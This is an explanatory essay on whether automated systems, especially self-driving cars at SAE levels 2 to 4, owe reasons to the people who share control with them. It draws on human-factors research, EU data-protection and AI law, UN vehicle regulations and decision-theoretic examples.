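# Explaining automated decisions to the people who share control: the arguments and the evidence from automated driving

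## What shared control is and what an explanation adds to it

In mixed-initiative control, a person and a machine can each start, suggest, change or stop an action, and control can pass between them. Examples include rescue robots, aircraft autopilots, and a car that steers itself along a motorway and asks its driver to take the wheel before roadworks. In each case the machine's decisions affect the person, who often has only seconds to respond. An explanation is a message that gives the reason for such a decision. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) calls it "essential" to explain every decision an automated system makes or suggests. Other researchers doubt this, and much of the evidence on the dispute comes from automated driving.

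### Who may take the initiative

Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term "mixed initiative" to 1970, when Jaime Carbonell applied it to a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. Roboticists adopted it in 1997. Jiang and Arkin found no agreed definition and proposed a strict one, under which an initiative is mixed only when each side has the authority to seize it from the other. The initiative can be anything from low-level steering to the choice of the goal. They complain that many systems described as mixed-initiative don't meet this definition, because the human can take control from the robot but not the reverse.

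*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) describes a robot that can run under human-initiative or mixed-initiative control. Under human-initiative control, only the operator can change the robot's level of automation, by pressing a joypad button. Under mixed-initiative control, software can change it too. The software compares the human-robot team's current performance with what an expert would achieve in ideal conditions, and uses the shortfall to decide when to switch.

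A car that can give control back but never take it would fail Jiang and Arkin's test for mixed-initiative interaction, though driving researchers still apply the term to such cars. The term has also spread to work with generative AI, where *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026) summarises design guidelines under which users should be able to follow and correct the AI's contributions.

### One car, three situations

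Suppose a car is driving itself through a city while its driver plays a number puzzle on a tablet. There is a construction zone ahead. A red car just in front has changed lanes three times in ten seconds, and its driver may be ill or drunk. Wiehr and colleagues outlined this kind of scene in 2020. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues built it in a driving simulator for *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (2021), along with versions with a car that stays in the left lane, a slow driver who brakes suddenly and a truck with an unsecured load.

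At 50 km/h, a driver who looks up thirty seconds before the zone is a little over 400 metres away from it. Roadworks can be on a map, so the car could have had the zone's location stored for days. But it can't detect the hazard from the red car until that car starts to weave, unless other vehicles have sent a warning.

Control over this car can work in several ways, which can be placed on a scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces the scale in ten steps, from a computer that offers no help (step 1) to one that acts alone and ignores the human (step 10).

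**The machine suggests and the person decides.** The car proposes to drop back from the red car, and does so only if the driver agrees. This corresponds to steps 4 and 5. A suggestion may leave little time for thought. Inagaki's example is the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which calls out "climb, climb, climb" when another aircraft is too close. Pilots should begin the climb within five seconds, though they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong.

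**The machine acts and the person may veto.** At step 6, the car announces that it will slow down and gives the driver a few seconds to cancel. At step 7, it starts braking before it informs the driver, who can then only override the braking.

If an automated car will not drive through a construction zone, the driver must take the wheel before the zone begins. This transfer of control from car to driver is a handover, and the car's signal for it is a takeover request. Inagaki would class the handover as trading of control, in which responsibility for a function alternates between human and computer. Power steering, by contrast, is sharing of control, because the driver and the system steer at the same time.

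Handovers are a weak point in any team. Jiang and Arkin cite errors in hospitals, where mistakes in passing patients from one team to another have contributed to preventable deaths. In one case they cite, a miscommunication of this kind led surgeons in Florida to amputate the wrong leg.

A reason has a different use in each situation. When the car suggests a move, the reason can help the driver judge the suggestion. When the car is about to brake, the reason can help the driver decide whether to cancel the braking. At a handover, the driver has little choice about taking the wheel, so the reason is useful only if it helps with the driving that follows.

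### Four kinds of message

The car can send the driver several kinds of message about the same event.

| Message | Example | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | A beep, or "Take over." | A signal that something is happening or required, with no reason |
| Advance notice | "In 15 seconds, you will get a handover request." | A warning before the signal to act, with or without a reason |
| Action message | "The car is braking." | What the vehicle is doing |
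| Reason message | "The red car ahead keeps changing lanes." | Why the vehicle is doing it |

Researchers do not agree on how to label explanations. Wiehr and colleagues, summarising earlier work, describe "the car is braking" as "how" information and "obstacle ahead" as "why" information. Other studies call the first "what" information. The sentences that participants heard or read are therefore a better basis for comparing studies than the names of the conditions.

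Real messages also mix these kinds. The spoken explanation in the 2021 simulator study contained a description of the red car's lane changes, a guess about its driver's state, and finally an instruction to take over before the construction zone. If a driver copes well after a message like that, either the reason or the instruction could have helped.

### What the driver must do at SAE levels 2, 3 and 4

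The information a driver needs depends on what the driver has to do. The usual scale for this is in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the standards body SAE International. It runs from level 0, no driving automation, to level 5, full driving automation. A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one vehicle can operate at level 2 on one road and level 3 on another. Hazard warnings and automatic emergency braking are outside the scale because neither performs the driving task on a sustained basis.

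A 2017 SAE International flow chart separates the middle levels of driving automation by whether the driver must supervise the feature in normal operation and whether the driver must take over when it stops operating normally.

At level 2 the driver must supervise. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the American road-safety regulator, describes the driver's role as "you drive, you monitor". The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat should have been watching the red car all along. Doing the puzzle on the tablet is misuse of the system.

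At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. The driver with the tablet is at this level. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) gives an approaching work zone as a typical reason for a request. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, a paper from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry body, says that a mechanical failure can in rare cases require the driver to take over without a request. It also notes that the driver can override a level 3 feature at any time.

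At level 4 the person is a passenger ("you ride", in NHTSA's words) while the feature operates within its set conditions. The car has to get past the roadworks or come to a safe stop on its own.

The purpose of an explanation changes with these duties. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) argue that a partly automated car's operation must be transparent when the car needs to hand over control, whereas at level 5 transparency serves trust and comfort more than safety. A message that reassures a level 4 passenger may therefore be little help to a level 3 driver who has fifteen seconds to take the wheel.

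### Situation awareness and workload

A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still lack situation awareness, or knowledge of what is happening outside. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels. At the lowest level, perception, the driver sees a red car and traffic cones. At the next level, comprehension, the driver understands that the red car is out of control and that the lane is about to narrow. At the highest level, projection, the driver expects the red car to swerve where there is no room to avoid it.

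A driver can take back control before becoming aware of the surrounding traffic. Wiehr and colleagues based the timing of their handovers partly on earlier research, in which drivers needed seven to eight seconds to confirm a takeover with a button and twelve to fifteen to first glance at the mirror and instruments. A beep makes the driver look up but gives no information about the traffic. A message that gives the reason can direct the driver's eyes to the right car and include what that car has just done, which the driver couldn't learn from a glance.

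Researchers can measure awareness by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking participants where the other vehicles are, what they are doing and what will happen next. They then check the answers against the simulator's record. The method tests knowledge directly, but it interrupts the drive, and the questions may prompt participants to watch for things they would otherwise have missed.

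Listening to a message also takes effort. Workload is the mental, temporal and physical demand that a task puts on a person, and researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a drive, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration, each on a 20-point scale. A handover could most obviously affect temporal demand, the feeling of being short of time.

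Driving data record what people did. Common measures are the takeover time, the accuracy of the steering afterwards, the distance kept from obstacles, and crashes or missed exits. A message that shortens the takeover time does not necessarily make people safer. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues that Wiehr and colleagues cite, drivers with five seconds to take over reacted faster than drivers with seven, but handled the takeover worse.

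### Trust, reliance and understanding

Most studies of explanations in cars are about trust. The common definition of trust, from John Lee and Katrina See in 2004, is the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as looking down at the tablet and leaving the red car to the automation. Walker and colleagues insist on separating trust from reliance because workload and time pressure also affect whether people rely on a system, so an overloaded driver may rely on the automation without trusting it.

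Trust is calibrated when it is high where the machine is reliable and low where it is not. For the driver in the example, calibrated trust means trusting the car on an open street and trusting it less near construction zones. Too much trust encourages misuse, and too little leads people to leave a good system switched off. Walker and colleagues consider overtrust the more serious danger at the lower SAE levels, where the driver is the safeguard, and undertrust the more likely problem at the higher levels. They also object that some researchers still try to maximize trust regardless of what the technology can do.

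Trust changes with experience. In an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues, fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first session and levelled off by the fifth. Limitations they had read about but never met on the road dropped out of their understanding of the system. The sample is small, but the result counts against explaining a car only once, in advance, and suggests that a single visit to a simulator measures trust before it has settled.

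Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. The Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA), which appears in both papers by Wiehr and colleagues, has 19 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Its six scales cover the system's reliability, understanding, familiarity, the developers' intentions, a general propensity to trust, and trust itself. Walker and colleagues warn that many trust measures lack objectivity, reliability or validity, and recommend using a single question only when there is no alternative. They also recommend measuring behaviour, such as how often the driver glances at the road, as an indicator of reliance.

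The scale for understanding measures only whether people feel they understand. A driver can give the top rating and still believe the car slowed for the cones when it slowed for the red car. To test understanding, a researcher has to ask why the car braked, or what it would do at the next construction zone, and check the answer. An explanation could make drivers feel they understand more without improving their understanding, and a researcher who used only a questionnaire would count that as a success.

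### The reason or the warning

When the car announces that the red car ahead keeps changing lanes, the driver learns why a handover is coming. The announcement also gets the driver to look up from the tablet several seconds sooner. People who favour explanations think the reason helps, because it tells the driver which hazard to look for and what to expect from it. Sceptics think a plain instruction to watch the road, given just as early, would help as much with fewer words, because the driver could spot the red car unaided. To test whether the reason itself makes a difference, an experiment has to give the same early warning with and without it, as the 2021 simulator study did.

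## The view that people are owed an explanation

Wiehr and colleagues write that mixed-initiative control systems "have shown" that explanations are essential. The one work they cite for this is Goodman and Flaxman's *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), which interprets a data-protection law that had not yet taken effect and contains no experiment on shared control. Its examples are loans, insurance and online recommendations. Its only simulation concerns an imaginary lender whose cautious algorithm turns down a minority group because it has too little data on them.

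In the 2020 paper, Wiehr and colleagues proposed to test whether drivers would find spoken explanations beneficial compared with a plain signal. They had not yet run the test, so the paper offers no experimental support for the word "essential". The word makes more sense as a claim about what people are entitled to. Wiehr and colleagues come close to saying this at the end of the paper, where they call it a "design error" that safety-critical systems cannot explain the causes of problems to their users. Their reason is that the programs take part in decisions that affect people.

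### Risk, blame and the claim to reasons

On this view, a driver has a right to the car's reasons whether or not they improve the driving. Suppose the car in the city proposes to move into the left lane, the driver agrees, and the car hits a motorcyclist. The driver may be hurt, and the police and the insurer will want to know why the driver agreed. A driver who heard only "Change lanes?" had little basis for refusing and can say afterwards only that the car proposed it. A driver who also heard that the red car ahead kept changing lanes could have looked at it, seen it turning off, and refused, or could at least have given a reason for agreeing.

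In *Explainability*, guidance written for the car industry, Omeiza and Kunze describe accountability as an exchange in which one side demands an account and the other gives it, accepting responsibility where necessary. They think passengers and drivers should be able to request an account immediately when the car does something undesired. They don't think a flight recorder for cars would be enough, because somebody would still have to explain causes and effects in terms that the people affected can follow.

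The person most at risk may be outside the car. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, discusses the "Molly problem", a case from the International Telecommunication Union in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and nobody sees it happen. A full and correct account of what the car observed and which road rules and signs it acted on would help investigators find the cause.

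Molly has as strong a claim to that account as anyone because of the risk she bore. She never shared control of the car, and a message on its dashboard would not have reached her, but an investigator's report could satisfy her claim months later.

The driver's claim is partly different, because the driver can still refuse the suggestion. Drivers don't need to know the car's reason in order to refuse, but they may need it to judge whether the suggestion is good. Those who can't judge this can only accept everything, reject everything or guess, and it seems unfair to blame them for the result.

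### The dispute over data-protection law

Goodman and Flaxman were writing about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and which has applied since May 2018. Several of its provisions bear on explanations:

- **Articles 13 and 14** require an organisation that handles personal data to tell people about certain automated decisions, including "meaningful information about the logic involved".
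- **Article 15** lets people request that information themselves.
- **Article 22** gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

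Recital 71 includes the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among these safeguards, but Article 22 does not. Recitals are part of the preamble, which gives the reasons for a law and is not binding.

Goodman and Flaxman argued that the GDPR would nonetheless "effectively create" a right to explanation. They thought an explanation should at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction. A loan applicant could then learn whether belonging to a minority changed the odds of approval, and which features most affected the prediction. They expected this to be hard for deep neural networks, whose learned weights people cannot interpret.

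Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), replied that legislators had enacted no such right. They distinguished a general description of a system from an explanation of a specific decision. A lender can describe in advance how its scoring system works, including the types of data it considers and the purpose of the score. It can explain why a particular applicant received a particular score only after the decision, unless the model is simple enough for anyone to work out the result beforehand. Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR guarantees only a right to the general description, which they called a "right to be informed". They also thought legislators had deliberately left a right to an explanation of specific decisions out of Article 22, because an earlier draft had included one.

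Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, disagreed with both papers. They accepted that no single provision is called the "right to explanation", but they denied that the right was "illusory" and based it on the words "meaningful information".

The EU's highest court took a position much closer to Selbst and Powles's in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit too poor. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used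 and how.

Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. *Computer says no*, a summary of the judgment by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either. The Court suggested that it could help to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) had proposed for automated decisions under the GDPR.

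The Court also stated that the explanation must enable the customer to understand the decision and challenge it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) noted soon after the ruling that it was still unclear how far black-box algorithms would make compliance difficult. But the old dispute now has a fairly clear answer for credit scoring, which is that people can demand the reasons for a particular decision after a company has made it.

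### A car that suggests a lane change

The right the Court upheld almost certainly does not cover a suggested lane change, because Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and the driver decides whether to follow the suggestion. A car that changes lanes or brakes without the driver's approval might meet that condition. If it caused a crash, the effect on the driver would certainly be significant.

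Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that the decision must also involve some evaluation of the person, however simple or complex the system is. An entrance gate that only compares fingerprints does not qualify. A car that picks a gap in traffic uses speeds and distances and does not evaluate its driver. If it evaluates anyone, it is the driver of the red car, whom it assesses as ill or drunk, and that driver never hears the message.

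Other decisions in a car come closer to what the law covers. A camera might track the driver's eyes, and software might then classify the driver as too inattentive to use the automation. An insurer might set a premium from recorded braking. Both use personal data to evaluate behaviour, and the insurer's decision looks much like credit scoring, but neither determines where the car should go.

Omeiza cites Article 12 of the GDPR for the view that explanations to passengers must be intelligible. Article 12 does require intelligible communication, but only of information that other articles already oblige an organisation to provide, so it does not create a duty to explain a lane change. Omeiza and Kunze themselves consider existing rules on explanation, including the GDPR, too general for automated driving.

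The mismatch comes from the law's purpose as well as its drafting. Data-protection law gives people a way to challenge decisions that others have made about them, and it was never meant to help someone make a decision jointly with a machine. In the Austrian case, a company used an algorithm to make a decision about a customer, who had no part in it, whereas a driver who accepts or rejects a lane change helps make the decision.

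### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is titled "Right to explanation of individual decision-making". The legal commentary *Right to explanation* quotes it as entitling people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. They can demand these from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Where other EU law, such as the GDPR, already grants the same right, that law takes priority.

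Article 86 looks more promising for shared control than Article 22, because it covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of an AI system's output, such as a bank clerk's decision to follow a program's recommendation. But it applies only to high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement. It expressly excludes the listed area closest to driving, critical infrastructure, which includes safety components used in managing road traffic.

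Adding cars to the list would not solve the problem, because Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to the loan applicant rather than the bank clerk. A driver who accepts the car's suggestion is in the clerk's position.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed part of the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

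Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

For cars, the AI Act works mainly through later legislation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Articles 102 to 109 require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts future technical rules for products such as motor vehicles and aircraft. One of those requirements, in Article 14, is that the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard or override it. This describes a driver's position much better than Article 86 does, but it does not specify whether the driver needs a reason or only a clear display.

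### What UN vehicle rules require the car to tell the driver

International vehicle regulations are far more precise about what a car must communicate, but they mostly require signals and instructions.

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must give a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. The visual signal must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Within four seconds, it must escalate the demand, and add a vibration or similar physical warning if the car is still moving. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds after the demand started before beginning a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop in its lane.

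A manufacturer may add explanatory text to the picture but does not have to. A car could therefore meet these requirements by showing the picture, sounding a chime and shaking the seat, without mentioning the construction zone. In the first section's terms, the regulation requires a notification with an instruction and makes the reason message optional.

The same regulation does require the car to carry a data recorder that logs the time and general cause of each transition demand, such as a planned event, an unplanned event or a system failure. An investigator can read that entry after a crash, but the driver who had to respond may have seen only the picture. The categories are also coarse, so the weaving red car and a sudden patch of debris might both be logged as unplanned events.

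British advice on automated vehicles has a similar emphasis. Omeiza and Kunze quote a recommendation by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, that investigators be able to interrogate a car's decision-making system after an incident. The laboratory also wanted cars to store key data from before, during and after an accident.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers level 2 systems and comes closest to the case of the suggested lane change. It provides for manoeuvres that the car proposes and carries out only once the driver confirms. The warnings it prescribes for inattentive drivers are instructions to put their hands on the wheel, look at the road or take direct control, and contain no information about the traffic.

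### Reasons for a challenge and reasons for action

The credit customer in Austria could study an explanation for a week and show it to a lawyer, but the driver with the tablet has perhaps fifteen seconds. An explanation that met the Court's standard would set out which data the system used, how it used them and perhaps what would have changed the outcome. The car could reach the cones before the system finished reading it aloud. "The red car ahead keeps changing lanes" takes about three seconds, but it would give the driver little basis for a legal challenge because it leaves out why the system classed the weaving as dangerous and why it ruled out dropping back.

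The distinction that Wachter and colleagues drew also fits poorly with the timing of driving decisions. In their scheme, the reasons for a specific decision become available once the system has decided. That is early enough for a loan, since the customer can appeal and the bank can reverse its refusal. But a car may decide to change lanes several seconds before it turns the wheel, and in those seconds a specific reason already exists and the driver can still act on it. After the collision, a data recorder and a good investigator could provide that reason as evidence, giving drivers, and Molly's family, everything they are owed under the argument from risk and blame except the chance to refuse in time. Anyone who wants drivers to get the reason before the car acts also has to show that they can use it while driving.

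## The view that people cannot share control well without reasons

The practical case for explanations predates automated cars. It comes from researchers who studied power plants, paper mills and airliners, where operators had the same problem that drivers of automated cars have now. These researchers argued that people who stop controlling a process soon stop following it, and that they make bad decisions when they return to it unless the machine helps them catch up.

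### The hardest moments go to the person

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks include taking over when conditions become abnormal. The operator therefore gets control when something has probably already gone wrong, and then needs more skill than usual.

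By the time an operator has to take over from automation, their skills are likely to have faded. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps. Someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from the last correction. Knowledge of the current situation fades too. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over an automated plant quickly can't do this, and can act only on "minimum information".

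The driver with the tablet might get fifteen seconds rather than fifteen minutes. A street is simpler than a chemical plant, but the driver faces the same difficulty.

Asking people to watch the machine closely doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Operators also cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because it can weigh more factors than they can, and faster. They can only assess whether its decisions look acceptable. If a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what operators should base that assessment on.

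Bainbridge concluded that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and criteria, and at a pace, that they can follow, even though this might be less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer can't trace the decision back to the point where the disagreement begins. A spoken explanation alone doesn't meet this requirement. For example, "The red car ahead keeps changing lanes" would meet it only if the automated car actually acted on the weaving.

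The paper is a short review of process control and aviation, with no new experiment. Some of the work it cites counts against giving operators more to check. In a study by Ephrath, performance was worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Bainbridge also thought people following advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves. She wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within a few seconds, so her argument fits a suggested lane change much better than emergency braking.

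### Machines that compensate in silence

In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, used this case to argue that the problem was poor feedback rather than too much automation. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have said, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would have started looking for the cause much earlier.

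In a second case, a fuel leak caused a growing difference in weight between the wings, and the autopilot was again compensating. The flight engineer noticed that the fuel in one tank was falling although the engines were drawing on another. He couldn't explain it, but he mentioned it to the captain, who sent him to look at the wing. While the engineer was away, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll.

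Anyone in the cockpit could have seen the turned wheel earlier. When Norman took part in an informal re-run of the incident in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed it again, even though he had read the accident report. So somebody or something has to draw attention to information even when it is in plain view.

But the flight engineer did not give a reason. He reported something puzzling, and the imagined first officer describes an action and wonders about its cause. Norman's cases therefore support regular reports of what the machine is doing and how hard it is working, which are closer to action messages than to reason messages. The cases are also selected accidents and thought experiments. Norman planned a formal experiment on the silent autopilot and the talking first officer, but the paper contains no results.

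Norman also saw that existing systems either told people too little or behaved like a "back-seat driver", and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to make a machine comment as naturally as a colleague. He added that equipment that never failed would need neither a human operator nor a conversation with one. In a later essay, he applied the argument to automated cars whose drivers must be ready to take over. He considered automation most dangerous when it was "mostly there", because the people supervising it would come to expect it to work.

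### Automation surprises

Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) describe "automation surprises", in which an aircraft's automatic systems do something the crew did not expect, or fail to do something they did. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, explain how these develop. A pilot enters a wrong setting, or the system changes mode by itself in response to its sensors. From then on, the crew's idea of what the aircraft will do next is wrong. They usually notice this from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when it flies through the altitude at which they expected it to level off. By then they may have little time to recover.

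Woods and Sarter found that the danger is greatest when three conditions come together:

- The system acts without an instruction from the crew immediately beforehand.
- The crew have gaps in their understanding of how it works.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

An automated car meets the first condition by design. Beggiato and colleagues' study of adaptive cruise control suggests that many drivers will meet the second. Any informative message could improve the feedback, and a reason might also fill some of the gaps in understanding. Drivers who hear "The car is braking" learn only about that occasion. If they hear twice that the car is braking for a weaving vehicle, they may be able to predict how it will respond to the next one.

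Woods and Sarter list pilots' questions and complaints, drawing on surveys, incident reports, simulator studies and conversations with pilots. The list includes "Why did it do this?" but also "What is it doing now?", which an action message would answer, and "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." The statements are paraphrases, so they show what kinds of trouble pilots had but not how often they had it.

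The complaint about interruptions reflects what Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle. As a situation becomes more unusual or moves faster, people need more information and have to communicate more. If dealing with the machine takes effort, they have to make most of that effort when they are least able to. A reason that would help a driver on an empty road could therefore be a burden in the seconds when the red car swerves.

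### How a reason could improve a decision

Put together, these arguments suggest how an explanation could help the driver with the tablet:

1. The driver looks up from the puzzle without knowing where the other vehicles are or what they have been doing.
2. The message mentions a particular vehicle and its behaviour, so the driver looks there first instead of searching the whole scene.
3. The driver compares the message with the road.
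4. The driver accepts the suggestion, vetoes it or, before a handover, prepares for the hazard.

A reason could help with the third step in a way that a warning can't. If the car proposes a lane change and explains that a van has stopped ahead, the driver can check the van first, instead of having to work out from all the traffic why the car proposed the change.

A driver can check a reason only when its cause is visible. Roadworks around a bend may be hidden from 400 metres away, so a driver who hears about them can prepare but can't check. A true reason can also accompany a bad suggestion. A van may really have stopped ahead, for example, while a motorcyclist is coming up fast in the next lane. A driver who checks the van but not the mirror will then accept the suggested lane change with more confidence than before. The sceptics' worry about over-reliance starts with cases like this.

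### What a useful reason is worth

An invented example shows how much the third step matters. Suppose the car's suggestions are right 90% of the time. Accepting a bad suggestion does 10 units of harm and rejecting a good one does 1, because a collision is much worse than a delay.

A driver who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones has no good policy. If 10% of suggestions are bad, and accepting a bad one does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, then accepting everything leads to an average loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 per suggestion, and rejecting everything to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

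Now suppose that reasons let the driver catch 80% of the bad suggestions but also lead the driver to reject 10% of the good ones. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.20 from accepting bad suggestions and 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 from rejecting good ones. The total is 0.29, less than a third of the expected loss under either fixed policy.

| Driver's response | Bad suggestions accepted | Good suggestions rejected | Average cost |
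|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Rejects 17% at random | 83% | 17% | 0.98 |
| Checks the reason against the road | 20% | 10% | 0.29 |

If the reasons merely persuade the driver to accept everything, the loss is 1.0. That is the same as for a driver who accepts everything without being given reasons, and slightly higher than for a driver who ignores the car completely.

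The view therefore predicts that people who get reasons will be better at detecting bad suggestions, and a higher rate of acceptance would not confirm it. The driver who checks the reasons and the driver who rejects 17% of suggestions at random both accept 83%, but the second incurs more than three times the loss. To tell these drivers apart, a researcher has to include some bad suggestions in the experiment and count the responses to good and bad ones separately.

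The benefit of a reason also depends on what the driver could have done without it. A plain early warning might get the driver to look up and catch 60% of the bad suggestions, while still wrongly rejecting 10% of the good ones. The loss would then be 0.49, and adding the reason would reduce it by only another 0.20.

The result changes again if the car is more reliable and 99% of its suggestions are right. The average loss is then 0.10 for a driver who accepts everything and about 0.12 for one who checks as accurately as before. Checking now does slightly more harm than good because there are so many good suggestions to reject by mistake. Accepting everything becomes the better policy once the car is right about 98.8% of the time, though the exact threshold depends on how much worse a collision is than a delay. These numbers illustrate Norman's remark that a machine which never failed would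 not need to talk to anyone.

### Acting, asking or staying silent

So far the car has always made a suggestion, but it could also act without asking or do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out how a machine should choose among these options, using an office program called LookOut as an example. LookOut read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing.

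Horvitz compared the options by expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. The program should act without asking when *p* exceeds a threshold *p\**, at which acting and doing nothing are equally good:

*p\** = *c* / (*c* + *b*)

Here *c* is the loss from acting when the user doesn't want action, and *b* is the loss from not acting when the user does. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action causes a greater loss when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. Failing to help causes a greater loss when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it.

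In the lane-change example, *c* is 10 and *b* is 1, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A car whose suggestions are right 90% of the time falls just short, which is why rejecting every suggestion was slightly better than accepting every one.

The car can also ask the driver. Suppose a question takes 0.2 units of the driver's attention and always gets the right answer. The car should then do nothing when the probability is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 98%, and act without asking above that. Horvitz's analysis also has two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

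It is reasonable to assume that people will answer an office program's question correctly, since they generally know whether they want to arrange a meeting. The assumption is much less safe in a car. LookOut's uncertainty was about the user's goals, while the car's is about the traffic, and a driver who has just looked up may have less information about the traffic than the car has. If the car asks only "Change lanes?", this driver's best option is to reject every proposal. The total loss is then 1.1 (0.2 for the question plus 0.9 for the answer), which is worse than not asking. If a reason reduces the loss from the answer to 0.29, the total is 0.49 and the question is worth asking.

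Horvitz's twelve principles include considering the user's attention, making the system easy to dismiss and limiting the harm from its mistakes, but giving reasons is not among them. His work supports explanations in shared control only when combined with Bainbridge's point that the person may be in no position to judge. He also treats every interruption as a disruption that its benefit has to outweigh, so his work does not support explaining every decision.

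### Uncertainty reduction as a rival account

Reasons may also reassure people who never check them. In 1975 the communication researchers Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese proposed uncertainty reduction theory to explain how strangers behave when they first meet. In their account, strangers are unsure what the other person will do next and why that person acted as they did. They talk and ask questions to reduce this uncertainty, and they tend to like each other more as it falls.

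The theory suggests that drivers feel uneasy when a car brakes for no apparent reason, and that a reason relieves the unease by making the car seem more predictable. The explanation only has to be plausible, so it can work even if it is wrong and the driver never looks for the red car. An action message announcing the braking in advance might work nearly as well, since it also removes uncertainty about what happens next.

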